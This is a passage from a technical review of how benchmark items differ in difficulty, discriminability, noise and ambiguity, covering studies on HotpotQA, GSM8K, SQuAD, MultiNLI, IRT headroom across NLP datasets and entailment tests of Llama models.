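| Readability of the answer | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Readability was nearly useless here too. Word overlap alone gave most of the full set of predictors' accuracy in predicting difficulty, which makes sense because a system has to find the right paragraphs among several irrelevant ones. Even the best predictions explain less than a fifth of the differences between questions.

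Some of the successful predictions reflect a weakness of DFGN. The most useful feature for predicting discriminability was the number of numerals in the answer. DFGN handles numbers poorly, so only its best-trained copies could answer questions with numerals in their answers, and these questions therefore separated strong copies from weak ones. A different network might not have this weakness, and Byrd and Srivastava list the use of a single network as one of the study's main limits.

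The scoring rule also affects the values that the features are used to predict. Some questions had negative discriminability because the best copies gave an answer slightly longer or shorter than the official one, while weaker copies matched it exactly. To predict these negative values, a model would have to predict where an annotator chose to end an answer.

In a follow-up, Byrd and Srivastava edited one question whose difficulty their method had predicted badly. They changed its answer from "Biola University" to "yes" and adjusted the question to fit. The predicted difficulty rose from −0.51 to 1.02. They concluded that the method tends to rate yes-or-no questions as hard regardless of their content. They did not run the edited question on the 148 networks, so the test does not show whether the question had become harder.

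### Difficulty factors stated in words

Word counts and network representations can predict difficulty without explaining it. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, had language models write the explanations. They worked with GSM8K, WinoGrande and six logical reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each question's difficulty with the one-parameter version of IRT from the answers of thousands of language models (5,000 for GSM8K and WinoGrande, 3,811 for BIG-Bench Hard).
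2. Show Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of hard and easy questions, with their answers and difficulties, and ask for statements that explain the difference.
3. Have a second model mark which statements apply to which questions.
4. Keep the statements that best predict difficulty on a separate set of questions.

One statement about GSM8K questions is that the solver has to work out a rate, ratio or percentage instead of just applying one. This was true of 9% of the test questions, which were about 2.0 units harder than the others on the IRT scale. In BIG-Bench Hard, the difficult questions included those that require putting at least five things in order. Most of the statements describe what the solver has to do, and few concern surface features such as length.

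On GSM8K, the statement with the largest effect on difficulty was that the official answer is wrong or contradictory. It applied to 1% of the test questions, and these were 3.7 units harder than the rest. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few questions, but the effect shows that difficulty estimated from models' answers partly reflects errors in the answer key.

Cui and colleagues then predicted the difficulty of new questions from the statements that applied to them. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict difficulty directly, and gave two large language models ten example questions with their difficulties. The table shows R², which is negative when the predictions are worse than giving every question the average difficulty:

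| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard tasks | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements in words | 0.373 | 0.580 | 0.090 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.362 | 0.646 | −0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.346 | 0.139 | −0.134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.080 |

The type of task seems to matter more than the method. The BIG-Bench Hard selection includes logic puzzles with three, five and seven objects, so much of their difficulty is visible in the text. WinoGrande sentences are short and similar to each other, and their difficulty often depends on a small piece of unstated knowledge. Human annotators who compared pairs of WinoGrande sentences agreed with the IRT estimates about which was harder in only 73.4% of cases. Cui and colleagues estimate that this level of agreement corresponds to an R² of about 0.45, so predictions could still improve even on WinoGrande.

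A statement that predicts difficulty may still describe something that merely tends to occur in hard questions. To test for causes, the team started from 50 questions in each of GSM8K and the BIG-Bench Hard tasks and changed only what a statement described. One GSM8K question asked for the total cost of three kinds of clothing, for example, and the edited version added a fourth. They gave the original and edited questions to 17 models for GSM8K and 16 for BIG-Bench Hard:

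| Edit | GSM8K accuracy | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To make questions harder | 45.0% → 29.8% | 60.6% → 36.8% |
| To make questions easier | 25.6% → 57.8% | 36.8% → 65.3% |

Accuracy rose when the edits were meant to make GSM8K questions easier and fell when they were meant to make them harder. This is good evidence that many of the statements describe real causes of difficulty, at least for these models, all of which had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Some models may have trained on the original questions, in which case any rewording could lower their accuracy, but that cannot explain the increases.

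### Predicting how well items separate students

Discriminability is harder to infer from an item's text, because it depends on how the answers of strong and weak respondents differ. Chen, Li and colleagues (*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, 2026) tested whether language models can estimate it for human readers, using 793 multiple-choice questions from Cambridge English reading tests. The questions had already been tried out on students. Discriminability here is the correlation between answering an item correctly and the total test score, so it cannot exceed 1, unlike *a* in IRT.

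The questions span four levels, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the most advanced). Average discriminability falls from 0.41 at B1 to 0.24 at C2, so a method can get a positive correlation across all questions just by recognising the level. The correlation within a level is more useful to a test developer, because it shows whether the method can pick out the better of two questions meant for the same students.

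In the first experiment, 42 language models estimated each question's discriminability from the question and its correct answer. Each model did this once with an ordinary prompt and once each in the role of a weak, an average and a strong student. Over the 168 combinations of model and prompt, the median rank correlation within a level was 0.012, and the highest was 0.172. Giving three of the models four examples with known values improved the correlation across levels but not the average correlation within them.

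In the second experiment, the models answered the questions without seeing the key. Chen and colleagues treated each of the 168 sets of answers as one respondent, and correlated success on each question with the score on the other questions from the same level. The table compares the main methods:

| Basis of the estimate | Rank correlation, all questions | Rank correlation within a level |
|---|---|---|
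| Best of the 168 direct estimates | 0.152 | 0.172 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on the text and known values | 0.215 | 0.014 |
| The language models' answers | 0.255 | 0.231 |
| Difficulty measured on students | 0.370 | 0.246 |

ModernBERT learned to recognise the levels but not to rank questions within them. The models' answers did nearly as well as a measurement from real students, but a rank correlation of 0.231 is too low to replace trying questions out on students. The estimates may still help a test developer decide which questions to check first, because the fifth of questions with the lowest estimates contained 37.7% of the fifth that actually discriminated worst, compared with 20% expected by chance.

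The useful information came from differences between models, not from the student roles. When a single model played all four roles, the average correlation was −0.006. Asking a model to act as a weaker student barely changed its accuracy, and only 8 of the 42 models scored in the expected order in their three student roles. The models' results partly matched which wrong options were popular with students (a correlation of 0.315), but barely matched which ones attracted weak students in particular (0.086), and discriminability depends on that difference.

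### Why the choice of respondents matters

Studies of text features disagree partly because they predict difficulty for different respondents. SNLI annotators, copies of DFGN, thousands of language models and students of English do not all find the same items hard. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.354 and 0.535 between models' error rates and human difficulty labels on two sets of competition mathematics problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found weak positive correlations between IRT difficulty and human measures on school science questions, but mostly no correlation or a negative one on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

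A text feature that predicts difficulty for one group may therefore fail for another, even on the same items. Numerals in HotpotQA answers are a likely example, because they predicted difficulty only while the systems had trouble with numbers. Task requirements, such as the number of objects to put in order, may predict difficulty more consistently across groups, although stronger models could eventually solve all of the ordering puzzles too.

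## How much each property moves scores on SQuAD and MultiNLI

A benchmark score depends on the mix of items as well as on the model. Kovatchev and Lease measured the size of this effect on SQuAD and MultiNLI. They computed difficulty, discriminability, model ambiguity and noise for every development item, and added length and perplexity for comparison. They then scored models separately on items with low, medium and high values of each feature.

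Difficulty changed scores the most on both benchmarks. Noise had a less consistent effect. Grouping items by noise changed the ranking of models in nine out of ten groups on SQuAD, but in only one on MultiNLI. This may reflect a real difference between the datasets, but Kovatchev and Lease also measured noise differently on the two benchmarks, and other parts of the experiment differed too.

### Features for spans and for labels

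| Feature | SQuAD | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | PVI; the comparison model sees only the passage | PVI; the comparison model sees nothing |
| Discriminability | Values from Rodriguez and colleagues, based on 161 systems | Two-parameter IRT, based on ten models |
| Model ambiguity | Variability of the gold span's probability over ten epochs | Variability of the gold label's probability over ten epochs |
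| Noise | One minus the word overlap between annotators' spans | One minus annotator agreement, as predicted from the text by DistilBERT |
| Length | Tokens in the passage | Tokens in both sentences |
| Perplexity | Perplexity of the question, given the passage | Perplexity of the hypothesis, given the premise |

To measure difficulty, Kovatchev and Lease fine-tuned two copies of BERT-large for three epochs on each dataset. On MultiNLI, the comparison copy receives no input. On SQuAD, it receives the passage but not the question, because the answer is part of the passage and a model without the passage would have nothing to choose from. Suppose this copy gives the gold span "Storms in the winter of 1891" a probability of 0.05, and the copy that receives both the passage and the question gives it 0.75. The PVI is then log₂(0.75 / 0.05), or 3.9 bits.

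Noise on SQuAD is calculated by comparing every pair of annotators' answers with token F1. In the lighthouse example, the two longer spans are identical, so their F1 is 1, and each has an F1 of 0.33 with "Storms". If agreement is the average over the three pairs, it is 0.56, and the noise is 0.44. That is slightly more than the 0.4 of a MultiNLI item whose annotators split three to two between labels.

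Kovatchev and Lease used GPT-2 large to compute the perplexity of the question or hypothesis given the text before it, and they treat this as a rough measure of how common an item's content is. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. They had considered using the perplexity of one text alone or of both texts joined together instead. They describe length as a baseline that shows how much a simple property of the text can affect scores.

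Computing all the features took less than 48 hours on a single graphics processor. Discriminability can take more computation because it requires answers from many models. Leaderboards supply these answers for popular benchmarks like SQuAD, but for a private or little-used dataset someone has to run the models first.

The paper does not state which version of SQuAD it uses, but 2.0 is more likely than 1.1. The discriminability values from Rodriguez and colleagues are for 2.0. The experiments also use 34 SQuAD topics, which is closer to the 35 articles that Rajpurkar and colleagues report for the 2.0 development set than to the 48 for 1.1.

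### Scores on ten groups of items

For each feature, Kovatchev and Lease sorted the items and split them into ten equal groups, so the first length group contains the shortest tenth of the items and the last contains the longest. They then scored every model on every group. The models and their settings stayed the same, so any change in score had to come from the items.

The SQuAD analysis used the published answers of 125 leaderboard systems with an overall F1 between 77 and 92. It excluded systems outside this range to limit outliers and make the plots readable, but the conclusions also held with all systems included. The MultiNLI analysis used ten publicly available fine-tuned models, run on the matched development set. These ranged from DistilBERT to DeBERTa-v3-large and included versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, BART, ELECTRA and XLNet.

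A score on a tenth of the items also differs from the full score by chance. To measure this, the team drew 200 random samples, each a tenth of the dataset, and scored every model on all of them. The middle 95% of a model's 200 scores is the range expected from chance. A model's score on one of the sorted groups counts as significantly different if it falls outside this range.

The table shows the standard deviation of a model's scores across the ten groups, in points, and the share of scores outside the chance range:

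| Feature | SQuAD, standard deviation | SQuAD, outside chance range | MultiNLI, standard deviation | MultiNLI, outside chance range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 12.5 | 92% | 21.0 | 95% |
| Discriminability | 10.6 | 91% | 7.4 | 88% |
| Model ambiguity | 8.3 | 68% | 4.9 | 68% |
| Noise | 6.6 | 66% | 7.7 | 87% |
| Perplexity | 2.9 | 33% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Length | 1.8 | 22% | 1.8 | 31% |
| Random samples | 1.2 | 5% | 1.0 | 5% |
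| Change of metric | 2.8 | | 0.1 | |

The random figures are close to what sampling error predicts. For example, an accuracy of 88% on 980 items has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 980), or 1.0 points. All four main properties change scores by several times this amount.

A single extreme group can account for most of a large standard deviation. Suppose that a model scores 95% on nine of the groups and 25% on the hardest one. Its average is 88%, and the standard deviation is

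√((9 × 7² + 63²) / 10) = 21.0

which is the figure for difficulty on MultiNLI. The real scores may well follow a similar pattern. If BERT-large gets 14% of the items wrong, for instance, its errors are enough to fill the hardest tenth, and the ten tested models are similar enough to BERT-large to fail many of the same items.

Scores fell as difficulty and noise rose. Models did well on MultiNLI items with high discriminability, but there was no clear trend on SQuAD. Models also did worse on items with low ambiguity. Low variability is typical of the hardest items as well as the easiest, and the low-ambiguity groups apparently contained enough hard items to lower the average.

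The row for change of metric compares exact match with F1 on SQuAD, and accuracy with F1 on MultiNLI. Kovatchev and Lease conclude that models are much more sensitive to changes in the data than to changes in the metric. The MultiNLI figure adds little support for this, because micro-averaged F1, a common form, always equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label. The SQuAD figures compare a moderate change of metric with an extreme change of data, since no ordinary test set consists entirely of the hardest tenth of another.

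For the same reason, the standard deviations are a poor guide to how much a score will change on another dataset. Kovatchev and Lease interpret the 7.7 for noise as the expected change in a model's score between two inference datasets that differ significantly in noise. But two datasets can have a statistically significant difference in noise that is much smaller than the difference between the cleanest and noisiest tenths of MultiNLI.

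They also argue that standard evaluation is inconsistent and unreliable unless it accounts for these features. The mix of items doesn't make leaderboard comparisons inconsistent, because every model answers the same items. Scores also change by only about one point on fresh random samples from the same source. The criticism is stronger when someone assumes that a model scoring 90 on the benchmark will also score 90 on other data.

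### Rankings on the same groups

A change in the items can lower every model's score without changing which model is best. To test rankings separately, Kovatchev and Lease worked in three steps:

1. They ranked the models on each of the 200 random samples and averaged each model's rank to get a reference ranking.
2. They used Kendall's correlation to compare each random ranking with the reference, and took the middle 95% of these correlations as the chance range.
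3. They compared the ranking on each sorted group with the reference and counted the groups whose correlation fell outside that range.

| Feature | Changed rankings, SQuAD | Changed rankings, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Difficulty | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Discriminability | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Model ambiguity | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Length | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Perplexity | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
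| Expected by chance | 0.5 of 10 | 0.5 of 10 |

The low counts for length and perplexity, and for noise on MultiNLI, are compatible with no effect. If each group has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold and the groups are independent, two or more out of ten will cross it about 9% of the time, and three or more about 1% of the time. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the high counts for difficulty and for noise on SQuAD, so those properties probably had an effect unless something else about the groups pushed them outside the range.

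A ranking can change because of noise, even when different models aren't better at different items. On the easiest items, nearly all models score close to 100%, so a few lucky or unlucky answers decide the order. The same can happen on the hardest items, where all models may score close to 0. Items with low discriminability separate models poorly by definition. In all these groups, noise lowers the ranking's correlation with the reference.

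The test also counts changes in the opposite direction. A group of highly discriminating items may rank the models more consistently than a random sample does, which also puts its correlation outside the chance range. The paper reports only the number of changed rankings, which doesn't distinguish better rankings from worse ones.

Some models do have different strengths, though. Kovatchev and Lease compared two of the best SQuAD systems, both with an F1 of 90 on the full dataset. One seemed to do better on easy questions and the other on hard ones. The second would be the better choice for a developer who expects mostly hard questions, although the leaderboard shows them as equal.

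### Predicting scores on new topics

Sorting items by a feature produces artificial groups, so Kovatchev and Lease also studied natural ones. They divided SQuAD by Wikipedia article and MultiNLI by genre, then tested whether the features could predict how a model's score changes from one set of items to another.

They describe the difference between two sets with six numbers, one for each feature. Each number is a standardised mean difference:

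SMD = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the feature's averages in the two sets, and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. Suppose that the questions on one article have an average difficulty of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and that the full dataset has an average of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standardised mean difference is

0.10 / √((0.04 + 0.0625) / 2) = 0.44

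The article's questions are a little less than half a standard deviation harder than average. Dividing by the standard deviation puts features with very different spreads on a common scale.

A linear regression then predicts a model's score on the new set. It starts from the model's score on the original set and adds a weighted sum of the six differences. On SQuAD, the original set was always the full dataset and the new set was one of 34 articles. The team fitted the regression to 29 articles and tested it on the other five. On MultiNLI, with only five genres, they paired the genres with each other. They repeated each experiment five times with different items held out, and compared the results with a baseline that predicts no change in score:

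| | SQuAD | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, no change predicted | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Average error, regression | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| R², no change predicted | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| R², regression | 0.49 | 0.92 |

The regression reduces the average error by 31% on SQuAD and 57% on MultiNLI. The baseline's errors also show how much scores differ between actual topics. A MultiNLI model's accuracy changes by about 2 points from one genre to another, compared with a standard deviation of 21 points across the artificial difficulty groups. On SQuAD, the typical change is about 6 points. Part of this is chance, because an article in the version 2.0 development set has about 340 questions on average, and accuracy on a random sample of that size would have a standard deviation of roughly 2 points.

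Changing the metric moves scores by 2.8 points on SQuAD and 0.1 on MultiNLI, still less than natural differences between topics move them. So Kovatchev and Lease's conclusion about data and metrics also holds for real topics, although the gap is much smaller than in their main experiment.

Forecasting scores on a new dataset with the regression requires that dataset's answer key, because PVI and variability both use the probability of the gold answer. Anyone who has the key can usually run the model and score it directly, so the regression is more useful for explaining an observed change in scores, for example by showing that a new test contains harder questions.

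The weights indicate how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Kovatchev and Lease divided them by the largest weight for each dataset:

| Feature | Weight, SQuAD | Weight, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Model ambiguity | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Perplexity | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Discriminability | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Length | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Noise is again the most important feature on SQuAD and a minor one on MultiNLI. But in the first experiment, noise changed scores slightly more on MultiNLI (7.7 points) than on SQuAD (6.6), so the difference in importance is probably not just because MultiNLI is less sensitive to noise.

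### Noise groups of unequal size

The ranking result for noise on SQuAD may largely reflect group size. About half of the 11,873 questions have zero noise. Kovatchev and Lease put all of these in one group, to avoid five groups with identical values, and divided the rest among nine smaller groups. The zero-noise group has about 5,900 questions and the others about 660 each, compared with 1,187 in each random sample used to set the chance range.

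Rankings from small samples are less stable, as the SQuAD 2.0 experiments of Rodriguez and colleagues also show. When many systems have similar scores, the gap between Kendall's correlation and 1 is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. Suppose, purely for illustration, that random samples of 1,187 questions have an average correlation of 0.90 with the reference, and that the chance range runs from 0.87 to 0.93. Random samples of the other two sizes would then give these results:

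| Number of questions | Average correlation with the reference | How often the ranking counts as changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,187 | 0.90 | 5% of the time |
| 660 | 0.87 | About half the time |
| 5,900 | 0.96 | Nearly always |

The large group counts as changed because its ranking is more consistent than the chance range allows. In this example, ten groups of these sizes would give five or six changed rankings even if the researchers had assigned items to them at random. The real number depends on how widely the correlations vary, which the paper doesn't report. But the nine changed rankings for SQuAD aren't comparable with the one for MultiNLI, where all ten groups are the same size as the random samples.

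Group size has much less effect on the scores. A random group of 660 questions would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points instead of 1.2. Variances add, and sampling error contributes only 2.6 (1.6²) to the observed variance of 43.6 (6.6²), so it explains only a small part of the difference in scores between the noise groups. Group size does affect the share of significant scores, because about 15% of random groups of this size would fall outside the chance range, not 5%.

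### Two kinds of noise

Even with equal groups, the noise results would be hard to compare because the measure for SQuAD depends on the kind of answer. Annotators have little reason to disagree about where a date or a name starts and ends, but they could mark a reason or an explanation in several ways. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that dates and other numbers make up 19.8% of the answers in the first version of SQuAD, while adjective phrases, verb phrases, clauses and other less common types make up 15.8%. Sorting by noise probably moves questions with long answers towards the noisy end. Systems could score lower on these because long answers are harder to match, even if the answer key is reliable.

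The scoring rule makes the effect of annotator disagreement even harder to interpret. Disagreement can be a sign of a difficult answer, but it can also make the scoring more lenient, because a question with several different gold spans offers more ways to score well.

If the study used SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable questions are a further problem because they have no gold spans to compare, and Kovatchev and Lease do not explain how they handled them. If the researchers set the noise of these questions to zero, all of them are in the large group, and the nine small groups contain only answerable questions. The rankings could then change because systems differ in how readily they decline to answer, regardless of the quality of the gold answers.

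This could also explain the large weight of noise in the SQuAD regression. An article with many unanswerable questions would have low average noise, so the noise difference would partly reflect the share of questions that have an answer. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers may have left unanswerable questions out of the noise calculation.

On MultiNLI, DistilBERT's predictions may be a better measure than the five votes for items whose votes depended on chance. But the predictions may also reflect other properties of the text that make an item hard for related models, which would increase the measured effect of noise on scores. The paper doesn't say which items DistilBERT was trained on, so its training data may have included the votes on the items it rated.

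### Two kinds of difficulty

The gap between 12.5 and 21.0 points for difficulty has a similar explanation. On MultiNLI, a comparison model that sees nothing gives each label a probability of about a third, so the order of the items depends almost entirely on the full model's probability for the gold label. On SQuAD, it also depends on how easily a model can guess the answer from the passage. In these invented cases, the full model always gives the gold answer a probability of 0.9:

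| Item | Comparison model's probability | PVI |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI pair | 0.33 | 1.4 bits |
| SQuAD question about the only date in the passage | 0.40 | 1.2 bits |
| SQuAD question about one of many names | 0.02 | 5.5 bits |
| Unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 question | 0.33 | 1.4 bits |

The date question is much harder than the name question as measured by PVI, although the full model assigns both answers the same probability. This should weaken the link between PVI and scores on SQuAD, which would produce a smaller standard deviation.

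The value for the unanswerable question assumes that the comparison model has learned how common such questions are. Rajpurkar and colleagues count 43,498 unanswerable questions among the 130,319 in the SQuAD 2.0 training set, or a third. If the comparison model gives "no answer" a probability of a third, the PVI of an unanswerable question cannot exceed about 1.6 bits. Sorting by difficulty would then put nearly all unanswerable questions towards the hard end, including those that every system gets right.

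Partial credit on SQuAD further weakens the link between PVI and F1. A model that splits its probability between "Storms" and "Storms in the winter of 1891" gives each a low probability, and so a low PVI, but it can get a high F1 with either. MultiNLI has no partial credit, since its three labels do not overlap.

### Discriminability and the models behind it

Kovatchev and Lease tested discriminability on largely the same models used to estimate it. The SQuAD values come from 161 systems on the public leaderboard, as do the 125 tested systems. For MultiNLI, they fitted IRT to the answers of ten models, apparently the same ten that they then scored. The same answers therefore determined both which group each question went into and the scores on that group. Some of the variation between groups results from this procedure and might not reappear with other models.

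A better test would estimate discriminability from half of the systems and measure the effect on the other half. SQuAD has enough systems for this, but MultiNLI does not. IRT cannot distinguish between items that all ten MultiNLI models answer correctly. If most items are like this, dividing them into several groups is largely arbitrary. This alone could explain why discriminability has a smaller effect on MultiNLI.

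The other features do not use the tested models' answers, but most of them each come from a single model. Kovatchev and Lease acknowledge that such features may contain that model's biases and recommend averaging over two or more models in practice.

### Ten models and five genres

The MultiNLI ranking test is also less sensitive because it uses only ten models. Ten models form 45 pairs, while 125 form 7,750. When two models swap places in a ranking of ten, Kendall's correlation falls by 2/45, or 0.04. Random samples probably produce such swaps often, which would widen the chance range so that only a large change falls outside it. Kovatchev and Lease suggest that the small number of models made the MultiNLI ranking more robust, but the ranking may have changed just as easily without the test detecting it. Either way, the difference in the number of models makes the two columns of the ranking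 table hard to compare.

The five genres cause a more basic problem for the regression weights. If the standard deviations are about the same in every genre, each standardised difference is one genre's average for a feature minus another's, measured in standard deviations. The differences between five genres can then vary in at most four independent directions, so different sets of weights for the six features give the same predictions. A weight of 0.16 for noise on MultiNLI is therefore weak evidence that noise is unimportant there.

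The regression's success on MultiNLI is uncertain for the same reason. Five genres form 20 ordered pairs, but the paper describes holding out one pairing of five, so the exact split is unclear. If the test pair was government documents and fiction, for example, and the training data included fiction paired with travel guides, the regression had already been fitted to models' scores on fiction. The SQuAD weights are better supported because each fit uses 29 different articles, but testing 125 systems on the same article adds only one new set of feature differences.

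### Findings that hold for both datasets

Within each benchmark, difficulty has the largest effect on scores, far larger than chance would produce. This is partly true by definition, because an item has a low PVI when BERT-large gives its gold answer a low probability. But 125 other systems on SQuAD and ten on MultiNLI tended to fail the same items, which the definition does not guarantee. Difficulty also changed seven of ten rankings on both datasets, in groups of the same size as the random samples.

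Items with more noise got lower scores on both datasets too, although the noise measure differs between them. Nie and colleagues similarly found that accuracy falls as human disagreement rises. The evidence supports a link between disagreement and lower scores, but it can't show whether faulty answer keys, long answers or real ambiguity caused it.

Length and perplexity had small effects everywhere. The effect of length on SQuAD may be smaller than the table suggests. All questions on one passage have the same length value, so they usually end up in the same group. If a passage is hard, its questions lower that group's score together. The random samples mix questions from different passages, so their scores vary less, and the test exaggerates the significance of length.

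Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found that the mix of items also matters for large language models. Their test was less extreme, because in most comparisons they kept all the items and changed only the weights. They tested 12 to 14 models on each of three benchmarks: HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and the adversarial inference dataset ANLI. They grouped items that the same models tended to pass or fail, then gave more weight to items unusual for their group in one version and to typical items in another. Across all versions, average performance shifted by up to 10%, and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14.

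These are the largest changes Ailem and colleagues observed, so typical ones were smaller. They also shuffled each model's right and wrong answers across the benchmark. The models' real answers were more alike from item to item than the shuffled ones, which confirmed that items are related. Shuffling also removes differences in difficulty, so this result may mean little more than that some items are harder than others. The study did not measure noise or ambiguity, and it cannot show which property caused the changes in rank.

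SQuAD and MultiNLI may still differ in ways that these experiments could not isolate. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) found that MultiNLI did little to separate strong models, while span-selection tasks such as SQuAD 2.0 separated strong models from weak ones well. That difference could affect how easily a ranking changes, regardless of noise in the answer keys. The leaderboard answers for SQuAD are public, so researchers could test the other explanations with little effort by repeating the ranking test on random sets of ten systems, matching the size of the random samples to the noise groups, and analysing answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

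## Which datasets still separate models

An item separates two models only if their abilities lie on the sloping part of its curve. As models improve, a dataset can stop separating the best ones even if its answer key is perfect. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues measured how well 29 English-language datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and SQuAD 2.0, still separated the best models as of 2021.

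### Headroom in 2021

The team used 18 models, ranging in strength from ALBERT-XXL and RoBERTa-large down to small networks pre-trained on only a million words. They tested each model after 1%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the maximum number of fine-tuning steps and at its best checkpoint, which gave 90 respondents per item. They then fitted a single three-parameter IRT model to all 29 datasets, putting the items on one scale.

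Their main measure, headroom, is the slope of an item's curve at the ability of the best model, ALBERT-XXL. With a floor of 0, the slope is a × p × (1 − p), where p is the best model's chance of a correct answer. The sharp item from earlier, with a = 2 and b = 0, has a headroom of 0.21 if the best model's ability is 1, but only 0.005 if it is 3, because that model almost always answers correctly. An equally sharp item with b = 6 would also have a headroom of 0.005 for the model with ability 3, which would almost never answer it correctly. Low headroom therefore means that a slightly better model will score about the same, whether the item is far too easy or far too hard.

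To compare datasets, the team took the item at the 75th percentile of headroom in each. The table shows the three datasets with the most headroom and three with very little:

| Dataset | Task | RoBERTa-large | People | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | Span selection; tracking who or what a text refers to | 78.7% | 93.0% | High |
| HellaSwag | Sentence completion | 84.1% | 95.6% | High |
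| MC-TACO | Questions about time, such as how often something happens | 55.9% | 75.8% | High |
| SNLI | Entailment | 92.7% | | Low |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 89.7% | 92.0% | Low |
| CommitmentBank | Entailment | 90.5% | 95.8% | Low |

In these six rows, headroom is high where RoBERTa-large scored far below people. But the correlation between headroom and this gap was only 0.21 across the 22 datasets with a human score. Headroom estimates whether the next model will gain any of the points left in the gap.

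Vania and colleagues also checked whether headroom can be predicted before stronger models exist. They refitted the curves without the four strongest models, and the datasets' new headroom values had a correlation of 0.955 with the originals. Quoref and HellaSwag were, however, among the five datasets whose headroom changed most.

Span-selection datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, had the highest discriminability. The team warned that this may simply reflect the larger number of possible answers. A weak model guessing among three labels is right a third of the time, which narrows the gap between its score and a strong model's, but it will rarely guess the correct span. High discriminability does not make span selection the best test of understanding, since the answer is always in the passage and finding it may take little reasoning. SQuAD 2.0 was also among the most difficult datasets, partly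 because some of its questions and answer keys are faulty.

### Items that group by label

A dataset's typical headroom is a poor guide to its individual items. Rodriguez, Htut and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Examples in Multi-Dataset NLP Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, expected items from the same dataset to have similar IRT parameters. They took seven models' answers to 63,018 inference items from eight datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI, and to 24,620 items from five datasets of product, film and other reviews labelled by sentiment. They estimated several dimensions of difficulty for each item and mapped the items so that those with similar values were close together.

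The items grouped by label, with no clear groups by dataset, so a positive review from one dataset was close to positive reviews from the others. Part of this result comes from the method. One of the seven models always answers "positive", so its row of the response matrix alone separates positive reviews from the rest. Seven models can also produce only 128 different columns of right and wrong answers, which is very little information for distinguishing tens of thousands of items.

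The constant answer cannot explain why negative and neutral reviews also formed separate groups. Labels mattered in the larger 2021 study too, where the 20 easiest MultiNLI items were all neutral and the 20 hardest were a mix of entailment and contradiction. A model's preference for one label could produce this pattern, just as a tendency to decline to answer questions affects scores on SQuAD 2.0.

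### Entailment datasets and larger language models

SNLI and MultiNLI were nearly saturated for models fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues asked whether such datasets could still separate general language models given only a few examples. By 2024, developers had largely stopped reporting entailment scores, and GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper had included one.

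The team tested Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models of increasing size. All six were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Each prompt listed the labels as lettered options, and the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability counted as its answer. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on every dataset except αNLI. One example helped a lot, but using more than four added little.

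SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI all separated the larger models from the smaller ones in both families. αNLI did not separate the two largest Llama models, which both scored about 85%. No model exceeded 70% on ANLI, whose items were written to fool earlier models. SNLI became informative again when models were tested without using its training set, so saturation depends on how models are tested as well as on the items.

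The datasets were less useful for tracking a small model's progress during training. The team trained two Llama-style models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens and measured how consistently accuracy rose, on a scale where 1 means it never fell. The model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.64 on SNLI and 0.77 on MultiNLI, while the one with 8 billion scored 0.05 and 0.34. Leaked test items did not explain the high scores, because accuracy was practically the same without the items that overlapped with the training data.

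The team read 40 of the largest Llama model's mistakes on MultiNLI to see what was left to improve, and all 40 involved some ambiguity or room for interpretation. In one, the premise is that someone thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that they thought they would like Liddy's best. The answer key has neutral, which is right if there was a third campaign. The model's answer was entailment, as was that of 66 of the 100 people who labelled the item for ChaosNLI.

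This is good evidence that the answer key limits the highest scores, but it does not show that ambiguity caused all 40 mistakes. The team did not examine a comparable sample of correct answers, and about two in five MultiNLI items have a dissenting vote anyway. The mistakes they print all come from ChaosNLI's sample of items that divided annotators. If the other mistakes do too, it is unsurprising that all 40 are somewhat ambiguous.

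Replacing the original key with the majority of ChaosNLI's 100 labels changed how well these divided items separated the models:

| Accuracy on ChaosNLI items | MultiNLI, original key | MultiNLI, new majority | SNLI, original key | SNLI, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |

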